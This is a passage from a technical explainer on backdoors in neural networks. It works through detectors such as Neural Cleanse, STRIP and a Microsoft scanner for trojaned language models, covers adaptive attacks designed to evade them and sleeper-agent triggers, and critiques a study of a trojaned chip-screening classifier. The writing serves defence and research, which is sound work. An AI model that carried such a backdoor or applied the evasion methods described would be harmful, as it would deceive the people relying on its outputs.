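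A provider's promise to train privately is also hard to check. *GPM* (2025) presents a backdoor in the noise itself, so noise can look properly random without providing the promised privacy. In tests of DP-SGD on MNIST, an attacker who knew the backdoor's secret could tell which of two nearly identical datasets was in use almost 100% of the time in most settings. The attack leaks information about the training data and doesn't plant a trojan in the model. But the limit on poisoned examples depends on the same noise, so a customer who can't verify the noise can't rely on the limit.

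## Detecting poisoned data, trojaned models and triggered inputs

Repairing a model can lower its accuracy even if it never had a trojan, and most downloaded models probably don't have one, so it makes sense to look for a trojan first. A customer can examine the training data, the finished model, or the inputs that arrive once the model is in use. All three approaches rely on the traces that an ordinary trojan tends to leave because its trigger has to override everything else in the input.

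### Filtering the training data

Weng and colleagues tested two data filters from 2018, spectral signatures and activation clustering. Both assume that a network's activations differ noticeably between poisoned and clean examples with the same label. This is plausible for dirty-label poisoning. A network recognises a real speed-limit sign by its digits, but it labels a poisoned stop sign "speed limit" because of the yellow square.

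Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry proposed, handles one label at a time:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of every training example with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which the activations vary most.
4. Score each example by the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples and train a new network on the rest.

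Suppose ten of 100 training images labelled "speed limit" are poisoned. In one direction, the clean activations centre on 0 and the poisoned ones on 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall average is 0.5, so a clean image scores 0.5² + 1 = 1.25 on average and a poisoned one 4.5² + 1 = 21.25. The variance in this direction is 3.25. If it is 1 in every other direction, step 3 will find this direction.

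If the two centres were only 1 apart, the variance would be 1.09 and the average scores would be 1.01 and 1.81. The filter could easily choose the wrong direction, and even if it chose the right one, it would remove many clean images. It also fails when half of the images are poisoned, because the average then lies midway between the groups and both get the same score. That could explain some of Weng and colleagues' poor results on heavily poisoned classes, but not their poor results on classes with less poison.

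Activation clustering compresses the same activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that moves two centre points until each example belongs to the nearer one. Because k-means returns two groups even for clean data, the customer needs another test to decide whether one of them is poison. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious. The customer can also train a new network without the suspected group and see how it labels that group's images. If it classifies them as stop signs, their "speed limit" labels were probably false. In clean-label poisoning, however, the new network would usually give the images the same labels they already have, so this test would miss the poison.

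Both filters need the data the network actually learned from. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *STRIP* that an attacker is very unlikely to send the customer the poisoned examples. The filters are more useful to a customer who trains a model on data that other people collected.

### Neural Cleanse, step by step

A customer who has only the finished model and some clean examples can search for the trigger instead. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues treat a trojan as a shortcut between classes. Making a clean model label every traffic sign "speed limit" normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but in a trojaned model a small sticker is enough. The smallest change that makes the model assign a given label to every image should therefore be unusually small for the attacker's target label.

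For each label c, Neural Cleanse solves

minimise over m and t: the average over clean images x of L( (1 - m) * x + m * t, c ) + λ * (the sum of the values in m)

The mask m and pattern t are the same as in the trigger formula given earlier. The loss L is small when the model gives the image the label c, and the second term penalises large masks. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The search goes as follows:

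1. Pick a label and treat it as the attacker's target.
2. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the mask and pattern by gradient descent. Change λ along the way so that more than 99% of the clean images still receive the label.
3. Record the size of the mask, which is the sum of its values.
4. Repeat for every other label.
5. Flag any label whose mask is much smaller than the rest.

Step 5 uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). To calculate it, the customer finds the median mask size, measures how far each mask is from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is then

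|mask size - median| / (1.4826 * MAD)

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model has ten labels with mask sizes 12, 55, 59, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 71 and 74. The median is 65. The distances from it are 53, 10, 6, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the median distance is 5.5. The smallest mask has an index of 53 / (1.4826 * 5.5) = 6.5, far above the threshold. The second smallest has an index of 1.2, so the test flags only the label with the smallest mask.

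Changing these figures shows how the test can fail. If a larger trigger raised the smallest mask from 12 to 50, the mask's index would be 1.8 and the model would pass. If five labels had trojans, with masks of 12 to 16, the median would fall to about 41 and the MAD would rise to 27.5, so the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7.

### What Neural Cleanse found and missed

Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. The test also flagged some harmless labels, including 23 in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels.

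The reconstructed triggers were often close to the originals. For a 16-pixel white square on handwritten digits, the search found a mask of size 12 in the same corner. But in a face-recognition model from another research group, the original trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. The search finds the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

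This difference can mislead a customer during repair. Wang and colleagues pruned neurons in that model until the reconstructed trigger's attack success rate (ASR) was 10.1%, but the original trigger's ASR was still 87.3%. Retraining worked better. They trained each model for one pass on a tenth of the training data (all of it for one small face dataset), adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images and keeping the correct labels. This cut the original trigger's ASR to 6.7% or less in all six models. The same retraining without the reconstructed trigger left the ASR above 93% in four of them.

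The search can be slow because its running time grows with the number of labels. For the model with 1,283 labels, it took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours. Completing the search only for the most suspicious labels and a random sample of the others, and stopping it early for the rest, reduced this to 1.3 hours. More complicated models could take up to 17 days without this shortcut.

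Larger experiments confirmed the weaknesses in the outlier test. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign images, the test began to miss square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 labels had their own trojans. Reconstruction still worked in that case, so a cautious customer could retrain against every reconstructed trigger without deciding which were real. When all 43 labels had trojans, this retraining reduced the average ASR to 2.83%.

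Neural Cleanse also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. If the trigger works only on stop signs, no small pattern will send all images to the target label. Wang and colleagues suggest searching every pair of original and target labels instead, but for 43 traffic signs this takes 1,806 searches rather than 43.

### Stimulating single neurons

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), which Yingqi Liu's team published in 2019, looks for neurons that can force a particular label. It runs a clean image through the model, then replaces one neuron's output with a series of values while keeping the rest of that layer unchanged. If some value makes the model favour the same label for images of many classes, ABS flags the neuron as suspicious.

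The example neuron from the discussion of pruning outputs 0 on clean images and 2.8 on triggered ones. ABS might set its output to 0, 1, 2 and then 3 for a picture of a stop sign. If the score for "speed limit" rises sharply between 2 and 3, and the same happens for pictures of warning signs, the customer has a suspect neuron and a suspect label without having seen the trigger.

Some neurons in models without trojans also strongly influence one label, so ABS then searches for an input pattern that drives the suspect neuron to the critical value. If adding that pattern to clean images makes the model assign most of them the suspect label, ABS reports a trojan. To run ABS, the customer needs the model's weights and a few clean examples.

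The method depends on a small number of neurons controlling the trojan. It would probably struggle with a more spread-out trojan like Grond.

Scanning a model too early can also miss a trojan. The BadBone trojan stays dormant until the customer adapts the model, so Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six models containing it as clean in tests that Help Net Security reported.

### STRIP and the entropy of blended images

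STRIP, a detector introduced by Gao, Xu and colleagues, checks each input while the model is in use. It lays a second picture over the input image, which usually makes the model less certain or changes its answer. If the image carries a working trigger, however, the model keeps giving the target label whatever the second picture shows. Grosse and colleagues saw similar stability when they added random noise to triggered images.

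For each input, STRIP does the following:

1. Make N copies of the input and blend each with a different clean image.
2. Run the blends through the model and record the probability it gives to each label.
3. Calculate the average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is.
4. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

The formula for the average entropy is

H = -(1/N) * the sum over all blends and labels of p * log₂(p)

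where p is the probability of a label for one blend. The entropy of a blend is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it is evenly divided between two labels.

This invented example uses four blends. Labels with a probability of zero add nothing.

| Blend | Probabilities, clean image | Entropy | Probabilities, triggered image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.01 |
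| 2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.68 | | 0.01 |

The entropy for the second blend of the clean image is -(0.9 * log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 * log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47.

The customer can set the threshold using clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the entropy of clean images had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. If the entropy follows a bell curve, 1% of clean images fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or below 0.97 - 2.33 * 0.30 = 0.27. The team set the threshold at 0.28. The clean image in the table would pass and the triggered one would not.

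With thresholds set to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each of two CIFAR-10 tests and one traffic-sign test. The paper states that STRIP always missed fewer than 1% of triggered images at this setting, but its results show that STRIP missed 1.85% when the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits. This may be because the digit model was very confident even about blended images. The mean entropy of clean digits was only 0.196, which left little room for a threshold below it.

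Trigger size made little difference to STRIP. It separated clean and triggered images perfectly when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, a kind of trigger that can defeat Neural Cleanse. It also worked on a model with ten triggers, each with its own target label. Ten blends were enough for traffic signs and added about 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that normally took 4.6.

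STRIP needs clean images and a model that returns probabilities, but no access to the weights. Its main weakness is against triggers that work only on certain classes. Such a trojan depends on other features of the image as well as the trigger, and blending disturbs those features, so the predictions may vary much as they do for a clean image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat such triggers as out of scope.

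### Attacks that remove the separation

Data filters and input detectors both look for differences between clean and triggered examples, which later attackers tried to remove. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors against two published adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which break the assumption that triggered and clean inputs have separable representations inside the network.

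At each layer, their own detector ranks clean images by how close their activations are to the input's, then records the rank of the first image with the label that the model finally predicts. For an ordinary speed-limit sign in a four-layer network, the ranks might be 3, 1, 1 and 1. A triggered stop sign that the model classifies as a speed-limit sign would have activations closest to those of other stop signs until near the end, so its ranks might be 60, 45, 12 and 1.

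An earlier version, TED, compared these paths with those of clean images from every class, which made the range of normal paths wide enough to hide an adaptive trojan. TED-LaST compares the input only with clean images that receive the same label and gives more weight to the layers where that class forms a clear group.

The table gives F1 scores on CIFAR-10. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of triggered inputs the detector catches. A perfect score is 100.

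| Attack | STRIP | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 97.3 | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Patch whose effect depends on the image's class | 8.7 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Adap-Blend | 8.2 | 69.4 | 93.7 |
| Adap-Patch | 1.9 | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| The team's most elaborate attack | 11.9 | 76.4 | 87.9 |

STRIP caught only about 45 of the 1,000 images triggered by Adap-Blend, based on its F1 score of 8.2 and precision of 47.4%. TED-LaST caught about 930, and also had F1 scores above 96 against both published attacks on traffic signs.

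Designing an attack to avoid detection can lower its attack success rate (ASR) and the model's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary patch trojan had an ASR of 99.8% and clean accuracy of 86.4%, while the most elaborate attack had an ASR of 84.1% and clean accuracy of 78.8%. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop. On traffic signs, however, the same elaborate attack had an ASR of 100% and clean accuracy of 99.8%.

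These test sets contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. TED-LaST's threshold flags about 5% of clean inputs. If one input in 1,000 carried a trigger, the detector would catch about 93 of the 100 triggered inputs in a batch of 100,000, but it would also raise about 5,000 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. A customer could lower the false-alarm rate, but would then miss more triggers.

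TED-LaST also needs 200 clean examples of each class and the activations from the network's layers, so it can't be used on most hosted models. The tested attacks targeted separation in general, so an attacker who knew about TED-LaST's class-by-class comparison might do better.

### Customers who can only query the model

A customer of a hosted model can still use STRIP if the service returns probabilities, but testing an input with ten blends means paying for eleven queries instead of one. Some other detectors, such as CBD, use a model's predictions to check whether the model as a whole is trojaned. Their results can give a customer reason to stop using a model, but they don't help a customer who has to keep using it.

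Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, take a different approach. Their method doesn't try to decide whether an input is triggered. It cleans every image before the customer sends it to the model, and makes no extra queries. The cleaning has three stages:

1. A network looks for a patch that doesn't belong in the picture. A second network removes the patch and fills the gap.
2. Another network estimates any pattern blended into the whole image, and the method subtracts it.
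3. The method adds a little random noise to disrupt very faint triggers, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

The order of the stages matters. When the team ran the third stage first, that stage blurred the edges that the first stage uses to find patches, and the ASR of a simple patch trojan rose from 2.4% to about 25% or more.

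The table shows results for four CIFAR-10 trojans. The last column gives the share of triggered images that received their correct label after cleaning.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 91.3% → 87.1% | 95.0% → 2.4% | 84.7% |
| Blended picture | 93.5% → 88.5% | 99.9% → 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Wave pattern | 90.1% → 87.8% | 99.9% → 2.0% | 74.7% |
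| Slight warp (WaNet) | 91.2% → 85.6% | 89.7% → 2.8% | 84.4% |

BDFirewall reduced the attack success rate to below 5% for all 11 trojans tested on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average. Predictions took about 30 times as long with cleaning as without it, although the method was much faster than earlier ones based on diffusion models.

The customer needs a small clean dataset that resembles the real inputs. Training the cleaning networks on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points on average and raised the attack success rate by 1.1 points.

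BDFirewall failed against a trojan whose trigger was a green car. Green is a normal colour for a car, so the trigger doesn't look out of place. Li and colleagues argue that such triggers are rarely practical because they work only on one kind of object, but an attacker interested in only that kind may not mind. The 11 main attacks came from public toolkits, so the results don't show how BDFirewall would fare against an attacker who expected it.

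### Scanning open-weight language models

Neural Cleanse can try each label in turn because a classifier has a fixed set of labels. A language model can produce almost any text, and its trigger may be several tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers.

A scanner from Microsoft avoids most of this search. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that trojaned language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and sometimes repeat them, including the trigger. They collected 6,120 outputs from 12 trojaned versions of a small model. The outputs contained a larger number of distinct poisoned examples than clean ones, and matched the wording of the poisoned examples more closely.

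The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, and it assumes nothing about the trigger or the bad behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
2. Group similar outputs and collect the pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. Cut these pieces into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, place each sequence in front of ordinary prompts, and score the model's response.
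4. Rank the sequences by score and report the most suspicious ones.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. The first concerns attention, the set of weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The tokens of a trigger draw heavily on one another, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them. The scanner measures this as

attention loss = β * the average attention from prompt tokens to candidate tokens

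where β sets how much this signal counts. A low value is suspicious. The second signal is a fall in the entropy of the model's output, because the trigger narrows what the model is likely to write. The third is a large difference between its outputs with and without the candidate.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In trojaned models with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the bad behaviour about half the time. Results varied among larger models, and some needed more of the trigger.

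According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a trojan that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly passing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters when scanning a public repository, where trojaned models are presumably rare, because even a small rate would mean that most flagged models were clean.

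According to The Hacker News, Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner can't examine proprietary models whose files are unavailable, works best when the trojan always produces the same output, and won't catch every kind of backdoor. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or trojans trained to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, as some of Hubinger and colleagues' sleeper agents were.

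*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether trojaned models reveal their triggers. Its trojan activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that wouldn't have activated the trojan. This suggests that a trigger defined by a topic is much less likely to leak than a fixed string, though the experiment sampled short texts with a single setting and didn't run the full scanner.

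### When the customer knows what behaviour to fear

An auditor may know which behaviour would be dangerous without knowing what would trigger it. To test this situation, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 trojaned language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The trojans included ones that made a model ignore its safety training or speak badly of a particular person.

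Gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger, but they found other strings that made the model answer harmful requests. A much simpler method tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on some 150 prompts, then ranked each by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger stood out in this ranking when the trojan worked well.

Because the team put the trigger on the list, this shows that a customer could recognise the trigger after trying it, not that they could find it. Testing each token on its own is feasible, but testing every pair from a list of 24,000 would mean trying 576 million candidates on 150 prompts each.

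Triggers based on meaning have been harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find conditions such as "the year is 2028" by searching for changes to a model's activations that produced the known bad behaviour. Their methods identified the trigger in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones.

A customer with access to activations can instead try to detect when a trojan activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes experiments in which a simple classifier, trained on differences between activations, could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary case, it scored the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. It worked even when trained on general contrasts that contained no information about the trigger. The sleeper agents were laboratory models, so the signal may be weaker in other models.

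### What each detector needs to see

The table lists the access each method requires. BDFirewall cleans inputs rather than detecting trojans, but the table includes it as an option for customers who can't use the other methods.

| Method | What it examines | Access to the model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Training data | Activations | The suspect training set |
| Activation clustering | Training data | Activations | The suspect training set |
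| Neural Cleanse | Finished classifier | Weights | Clean labelled examples |
| ABS | Finished classifier | Weights and activations | A few clean examples |
| Microsoft scanner | Finished language model | Model files | Generic prompts |
| STRIP | Each input | Queries that return probabilities | Clean examples |
| TED-LaST | Each input | Activations from many layers | 200 clean labelled examples per class in the main tests |
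| BDFirewall | Each input | None beyond normal use | A small clean dataset similar to the real inputs |

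## One outsourced model tested against six defences

Pan and Mishra tested six defences against one trojan in a model that a chip company might well outsource. Few other studies test so many defences on the same outsourced model, but several of Pan and Mishra's tests are weaker than the names of the defences suggest.

### Screening chip designs

Chip makers buy parts of their designs from outside vendors, and a dishonest vendor can hide a malicious circuit in one. When a rare combination of signals occurs, a few added logic gates invert an output, leak a secret or stop the chip from working. Simulation rarely exposes such a circuit, because a modern chip has too many possible inputs to try. Researchers therefore train classifiers to find malicious circuits in the netlist, a list of the design's gates and the connections between them.

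Pan and Mishra's classifier uses simple counts for each suspicious region of a netlist, such as the number of gate inputs, memory elements and loops nearby. They labelled 50 netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test circuits, as clean, then inserted malicious circuits at random to create the malicious examples. With no AI trojan in it, the classifier was 98.5% accurate.

A trojan in this classifier could let a malicious circuit pass the screening. Pan and Mishra's trojan is a second network merged into the first, and its trigger is a small change to a circuit that doesn't affect what the circuit does. They built three versions, using a small fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network (LeNet) and a 22-layer network (GoogleNet) as the second network. All three reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% before any defence.

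Pan and Mishra tested only STRIP in an earlier conference paper, *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*. They define the ASR there as the share of modified circuits that the model labels wrongly. This definition also counts mistakes unrelated to the trojan, which affects some of the results below.

### Adversarial retraining by the customer

In the partially outsourced setting, the customer downloads the trojaned model and retrains it for 200 passes over circuits the attacker has never seen. Pan and Mishra compared ordinary retraining with a form of adversarial training in which the customer also trains on randomly altered circuits. They ran the same comparison for an evasion attack that puts no trojan in the model, taken from *Generating Adversarial Examples for Hardware-Trojan Detection at Gate-Level Netlists* (Nozawa, Hasegawa and colleagues,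 2021).

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary retraining | ASR, ordinary retraining | Accuracy, adversarial retraining | ASR, adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, fully connected | 90.3% | 65.5% | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| Trojan, LeNet | 98.5% | 77.7% | 98.0% | 68.0% |
| Trojan, GoogleNet | 99.5% | 82.1% | 94.6% | 76.1% |
| Evasion attack | 99.2% | 14.5% | 94.0% | 11.1% |

Adversarial retraining lowered the trojans' attack success rate by only 5 to 10 percentage points more than ordinary retraining did, and it reduced accuracy by up to 15 points. Pan and Mishra explain that random changes to a circuit can't cover every condition that might set off the trigger, so the trojan still works under the conditions that the customer's examples missed. The customer could generate many more examples, but Pan and Mishra consider that too expensive.

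This was a much weaker defence than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which searches for the worst change to each example. Suppose one in 100 of the allowed changes to a circuit activates the trojan. A customer who makes one random change to each circuit will include the trigger in 1% of the altered examples. If the customer tries 100 random changes per circuit and keeps the one with the highest loss, the trigger will be among the changes tried for 63% of circuits. The customer will often keep it, because a working trigger makes the model confidently wrong. Trying 100 changes takes 100 passes through the model, which is practical for a small classifier like this one.

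The projected gradient descent that works on images would be harder to use here, because gate counts have to be whole numbers and not every set of counts corresponds to a real circuit. Hasegawa, Hidano and colleagues (2022) still developed a version of adversarial training for chip screening in *R-HTDetector*, and reported that it withstood evasion attacks on Trust-Hub circuits without losing accuracy. They didn't test it on a trojaned model.

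The customer in Pan and Mishra's test also had an unrealistic advantage, because the random alterations came from the same set of patterns the attacker used. A real customer wouldn't know which kinds of change to try.

The fully connected version shows why the definition of ASR matters. After adversarial retraining, the model misclassified 24.9% of ordinary circuits. If it would have misclassified the same share of modified circuits without the trojan, the trojan accounts for only about 36 points of the 60.5% ASR. After ordinary retraining, the same subtraction leaves about 56 points of the 65.5% ASR. By this rough estimate, adversarial retraining reduced the trojan's effect by about 20 points rather than five, although the resulting model was too inaccurate to be very useful. For the other two versions, the estimated drop is 10 or 11 points.

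Pan and Mishra don't report how many circuits or repeated runs each figure is based on. Two separate tests on 200 circuits each would typically differ by about five points by chance, so the smallest drop is weak evidence by itself. But all three trojans weakened, which makes a real effect more likely.

The evasion attack's low ASR can't be fairly compared with the trojans' ASR. The attack's changes to inputs were designed for a particular model and lost their effect once retraining altered that model. An attacker who could study the retrained model might compute new changes. The trojan's advantage is that its trigger keeps working without this step.

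### Pruning and Bayesian networks

Pruning depended almost entirely on whether the two networks had been merged. The table gives the ASR after pruning.

| Second network | Merged | Not merged |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 95.6% | 33.8% |
| LeNet | 99.6% | 25.5% |
| GoogleNet | 99.8% | 11.6% |
| Average | 98.3% | 23.6% |

Pan and Mishra argue that merging spreads the trojan over neurons the model also needs, so none of them looks redundant. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which trojans that shared neurons with the real task survived pruning. The unmerged trojan is mainly a comparison, because a customer could easily notice the extra network.

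The result is hard to generalise because Pan and Mishra don't report how many neurons they removed, how accurate the pruned models were or whether they fine-tuned them afterwards. The earlier experiments suggest that light pruning does little and that fine-tuning can weaken shared-neuron trojans.

Bayesian networks, whose weights are random, kept the ASR below 50% in 30 trials of each version, at a trigger strength that gave an ASR of 100% in ordinary networks. The simplest version had the lowest ASR. But with only two labels, a model that guessed at random would mislabel half of the modified circuits. An ASR near 50% would therefore mean that the attacker no longer controlled the label, but also that the screening was useless for those circuits. Pan and Mishra don't give the Bayesian models' accuracy on ordinary circuits.

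They recommend Bayesian networks as a powerful defence, yet also call them unsuitable for chip screening. Their first objection, the amount of computation these networks need, is fair. Their second is that the networks require cause-and-effect relationships between random variables. That describes a different kind of model with a similar name, a diagram of linked probabilities, and not a neural network with random weights. A stronger reason for caution is that Pan and Mishra later designed an adaptive attack against Bayesian neural networks that reached an ASR of 100%.

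### Detecting a trojan when there are only two labels

Neural Cleanse correctly classified 89.3% of cases on average and ABS 77.1%. Their running times differed enormously on the largest network.

| Second network | Neural Cleanse accuracy | Neural Cleanse time | ABS accuracy | ABS time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 98.3% | 17.6 s | 84.4% | 48 s |
| LeNet | 82.5% | 79.5 s | 78.0% | 20.5 s |
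| GoogleNet | 87.1% | 16,445.8 s | 69.0% | 176.8 s |
| Average | 89.3% | 5,514.3 s | 77.1% | 81.8 s |

Neural Cleanse averaged about an hour and a half, almost entirely because of GoogleNet, which took more than four and a half hours. On the smallest network, Neural Cleanse was faster than ABS. Pan and Mishra don't report how many models they scanned or the false-alarm rate, so a customer can't tell how much to trust a warning.

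Pan and Mishra's version of Neural Cleanse also differs from the published one. The published method uses gradient descent to search for a trigger, while Pan and Mishra applied random patterns to a circuit until one caused a large change in the output. They criticise Neural Cleanse for relying on random choices and for lacking guidance on which changes to try, but those criticisms apply to their own version.

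They had a good reason to change it, since the original test flags outliers among the labels, which can't work when there are only two. Suppose the smallest triggers for "clean" and "malicious" have sizes 3 and 300. The median is 151.5, and both sizes are 148.5 away from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 148.5. Both labels then get an anomaly index of 148.5 / (1.4826 * 148.5) = 0.67. Any other pair of unequal sizes gives the same index, which is below the threshold of 2, so the test can never flag a label.

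Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, designed a replacement that examines each class separately. It works as follows:

1. Take a clean example and find the smallest change that makes the model give it the other label.
2. Apply the same change to other examples of that class and record how many of them switch label too.
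3. Repeat the search from different random starting points, adding any new examples that switch, until several searches in a row find none.
4. Do the same for every example in the class and average the results.
5. If the average share that switches is above one half, report the other label as a trojan's target.

The changes that fool an honest model rarely transfer to other examples, whereas a trigger usually does. Xiang and colleagues show that the average share, which they call expected transferability, equals

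1/2 + 1/2 * (P_both - P_neither)

Here P_both is the probability that, for two random examples of the class, each one's change also works on the other, and P_neither is the probability that neither change does. In an invented example, a clean model with a P_both of 10% and a P_neither of 70% would score 0.2, while a trojaned model with 85% and 5% would score 0.9.

The threshold of one half doesn't depend on the dataset, so the customer needs no clean models for comparison. But Xiang and colleagues tested the method on images, and to use it on netlists, a customer would have to restrict the search to changes that a real circuit allows.

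### STRIP on circuits

STRIP blends an input with several clean ones and flags it if the model's predictions stay unusually stable. In Pan and Mishra's test, the entropy of triggered circuits overlapped with that of clean circuits, so no threshold could separate them completely. Pan and Mishra show the distributions as graphs and don't give a detection rate. The evasion attack's circuits were easy to separate from clean ones.

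They attribute the overlap to a trigger that leaves the features used for screening unchanged. Two other causes seem possible. A bright patch stays visible in a blend of two photographs, but blending two lists of counts may erase the values that set off a trigger. A two-label model that is right 98.5% of the time may also be very confident about blended clean inputs, as the handwritten-digit model was.

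In the original STRIP paper, Gao and colleagues assume that the customer has only clean data. Pan and Mishra wrongly claim that the customer needs examples containing the trigger, and conclude that STRIP isn't effective in realistic settings. But in their own experiment, they describe a threshold based on clean inputs.

### Which defences each customer can use

Pan and Mishra list Bayesian networks and STRIP as suitable for fully outsourced training in a summary table, but rule out both in the text. They argue that a provider who hides the model's structure could pass off an ordinary network as a Bayesian one, and that STRIP needs probabilities but the customer receives only a label.

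The text is right about Bayesian networks, but a customer can use STRIP if the service returns probabilities.

The table below corrects these points and compares a customer who can only send inputs to the model with one who downloads the weights and retrains them.

| Defence | Result against the merged trojan | Customer with queries only | Customer who retrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial retraining | ASR of 60.5% to 76.1% | No | Yes |
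| Pruning | Average ASR of 98.3% | No | Yes |
| Bayesian network | ASR below 50% | No | Yes, if the customer controls the Bayesian training |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.3% of cases classified correctly | Only the random version | Yes |
| ABS | 77.1% of cases classified correctly | No | Yes |
| STRIP | Entropies overlap | If the service returns probabilities | Yes |

Pan and Mishra state that Neural Cleanse needs the model's parameters. That is true of the original, which follows gradients, but the random version they describe only compares the model's outputs, so a customer of a hosted service could run it by paying for the queries. The number of queries averaged 58 for the smallest network and about 2,100 for the largest.

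A customer who fully outsources a model may still get more than query access. In Pan and Mishra's fully outsourced setting, the customer downloads the model, and the provider hides its structure only if the customer hasn't asked to see it. A customer who insists on readable weights and keeps some clean data can use the other defences as well.

### The same defences on eight image trojans

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a broader comparison, reports very different results for adversarial retraining. It presents a public platform for testing trojans in image classifiers. The final version includes eight attacks and 14 defences. The researchers built ten trojaned models for each attack and setting, and ran most of the main tests on CIFAR-10.

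| Defence | Result across the attacks |
|---|---|
| Adversarial retraining | ASR falls by 83 to 100 points |
| Fine-Pruning | ASR falls by 27 to 100 points |
| Neural Cleanse | Average anomaly index above 2 for six of eight attacks |
| ABS | Average anomaly index above 2 for all seven attacks tested |
| STRIP | Catches 7% to 99% of triggered images, with 5% false alarms |

Pang and colleagues retrained the delivered models using the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues. Afterwards, the ASR was about 10% for seven of the eight trojans, as random guessing among ten classes would produce, and zero for the eighth. Clean accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points from about 95%, whereas Fine-Pruning changed it by at most 0.4 points. Adversarial retraining also took about 4.7 hours per model, compared with 35 minutes for Fine-Pruning.

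This contrast supports the view that Pan and Mishra's random alterations were too weak, but doesn't prove it, because the two studies also used different data and trojans. Most of the TrojanZoo triggers were small patches, and a larger or more unusual trigger might have survived the retraining.

The trojan whose ASR fell to zero adds a separate module to the model instead of merging with it. Fine-Pruning also removed it completely, which is consistent with Pan and Mishra's finding that pruning worked far better on unmerged networks. Neural Cleanse missed it entirely, with an average index of 0.04.

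The detectors also compare differently in TrojanZoo, where ABS found more of the trojans than Neural Cleanse and both took about half an hour per model. Pan and Mishra found Neural Cleanse more accurate but far slower, a ranking that may reflect their random version of the method or the two-label task.

These figures make STRIP's poor result on circuits less surprising. When set to flag 5% of clean images, STRIP caught only 7% of images with a BadNets patch. It caught over 90% for the two attacks with the strongest triggers, which still dominated the prediction after blending. Gao and colleagues had found almost perfect detection of patches on the same dataset, so a customer shouldn't assume that STRIP's published detection rates will carry over to another model.

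### Adaptive attacks and combined defences

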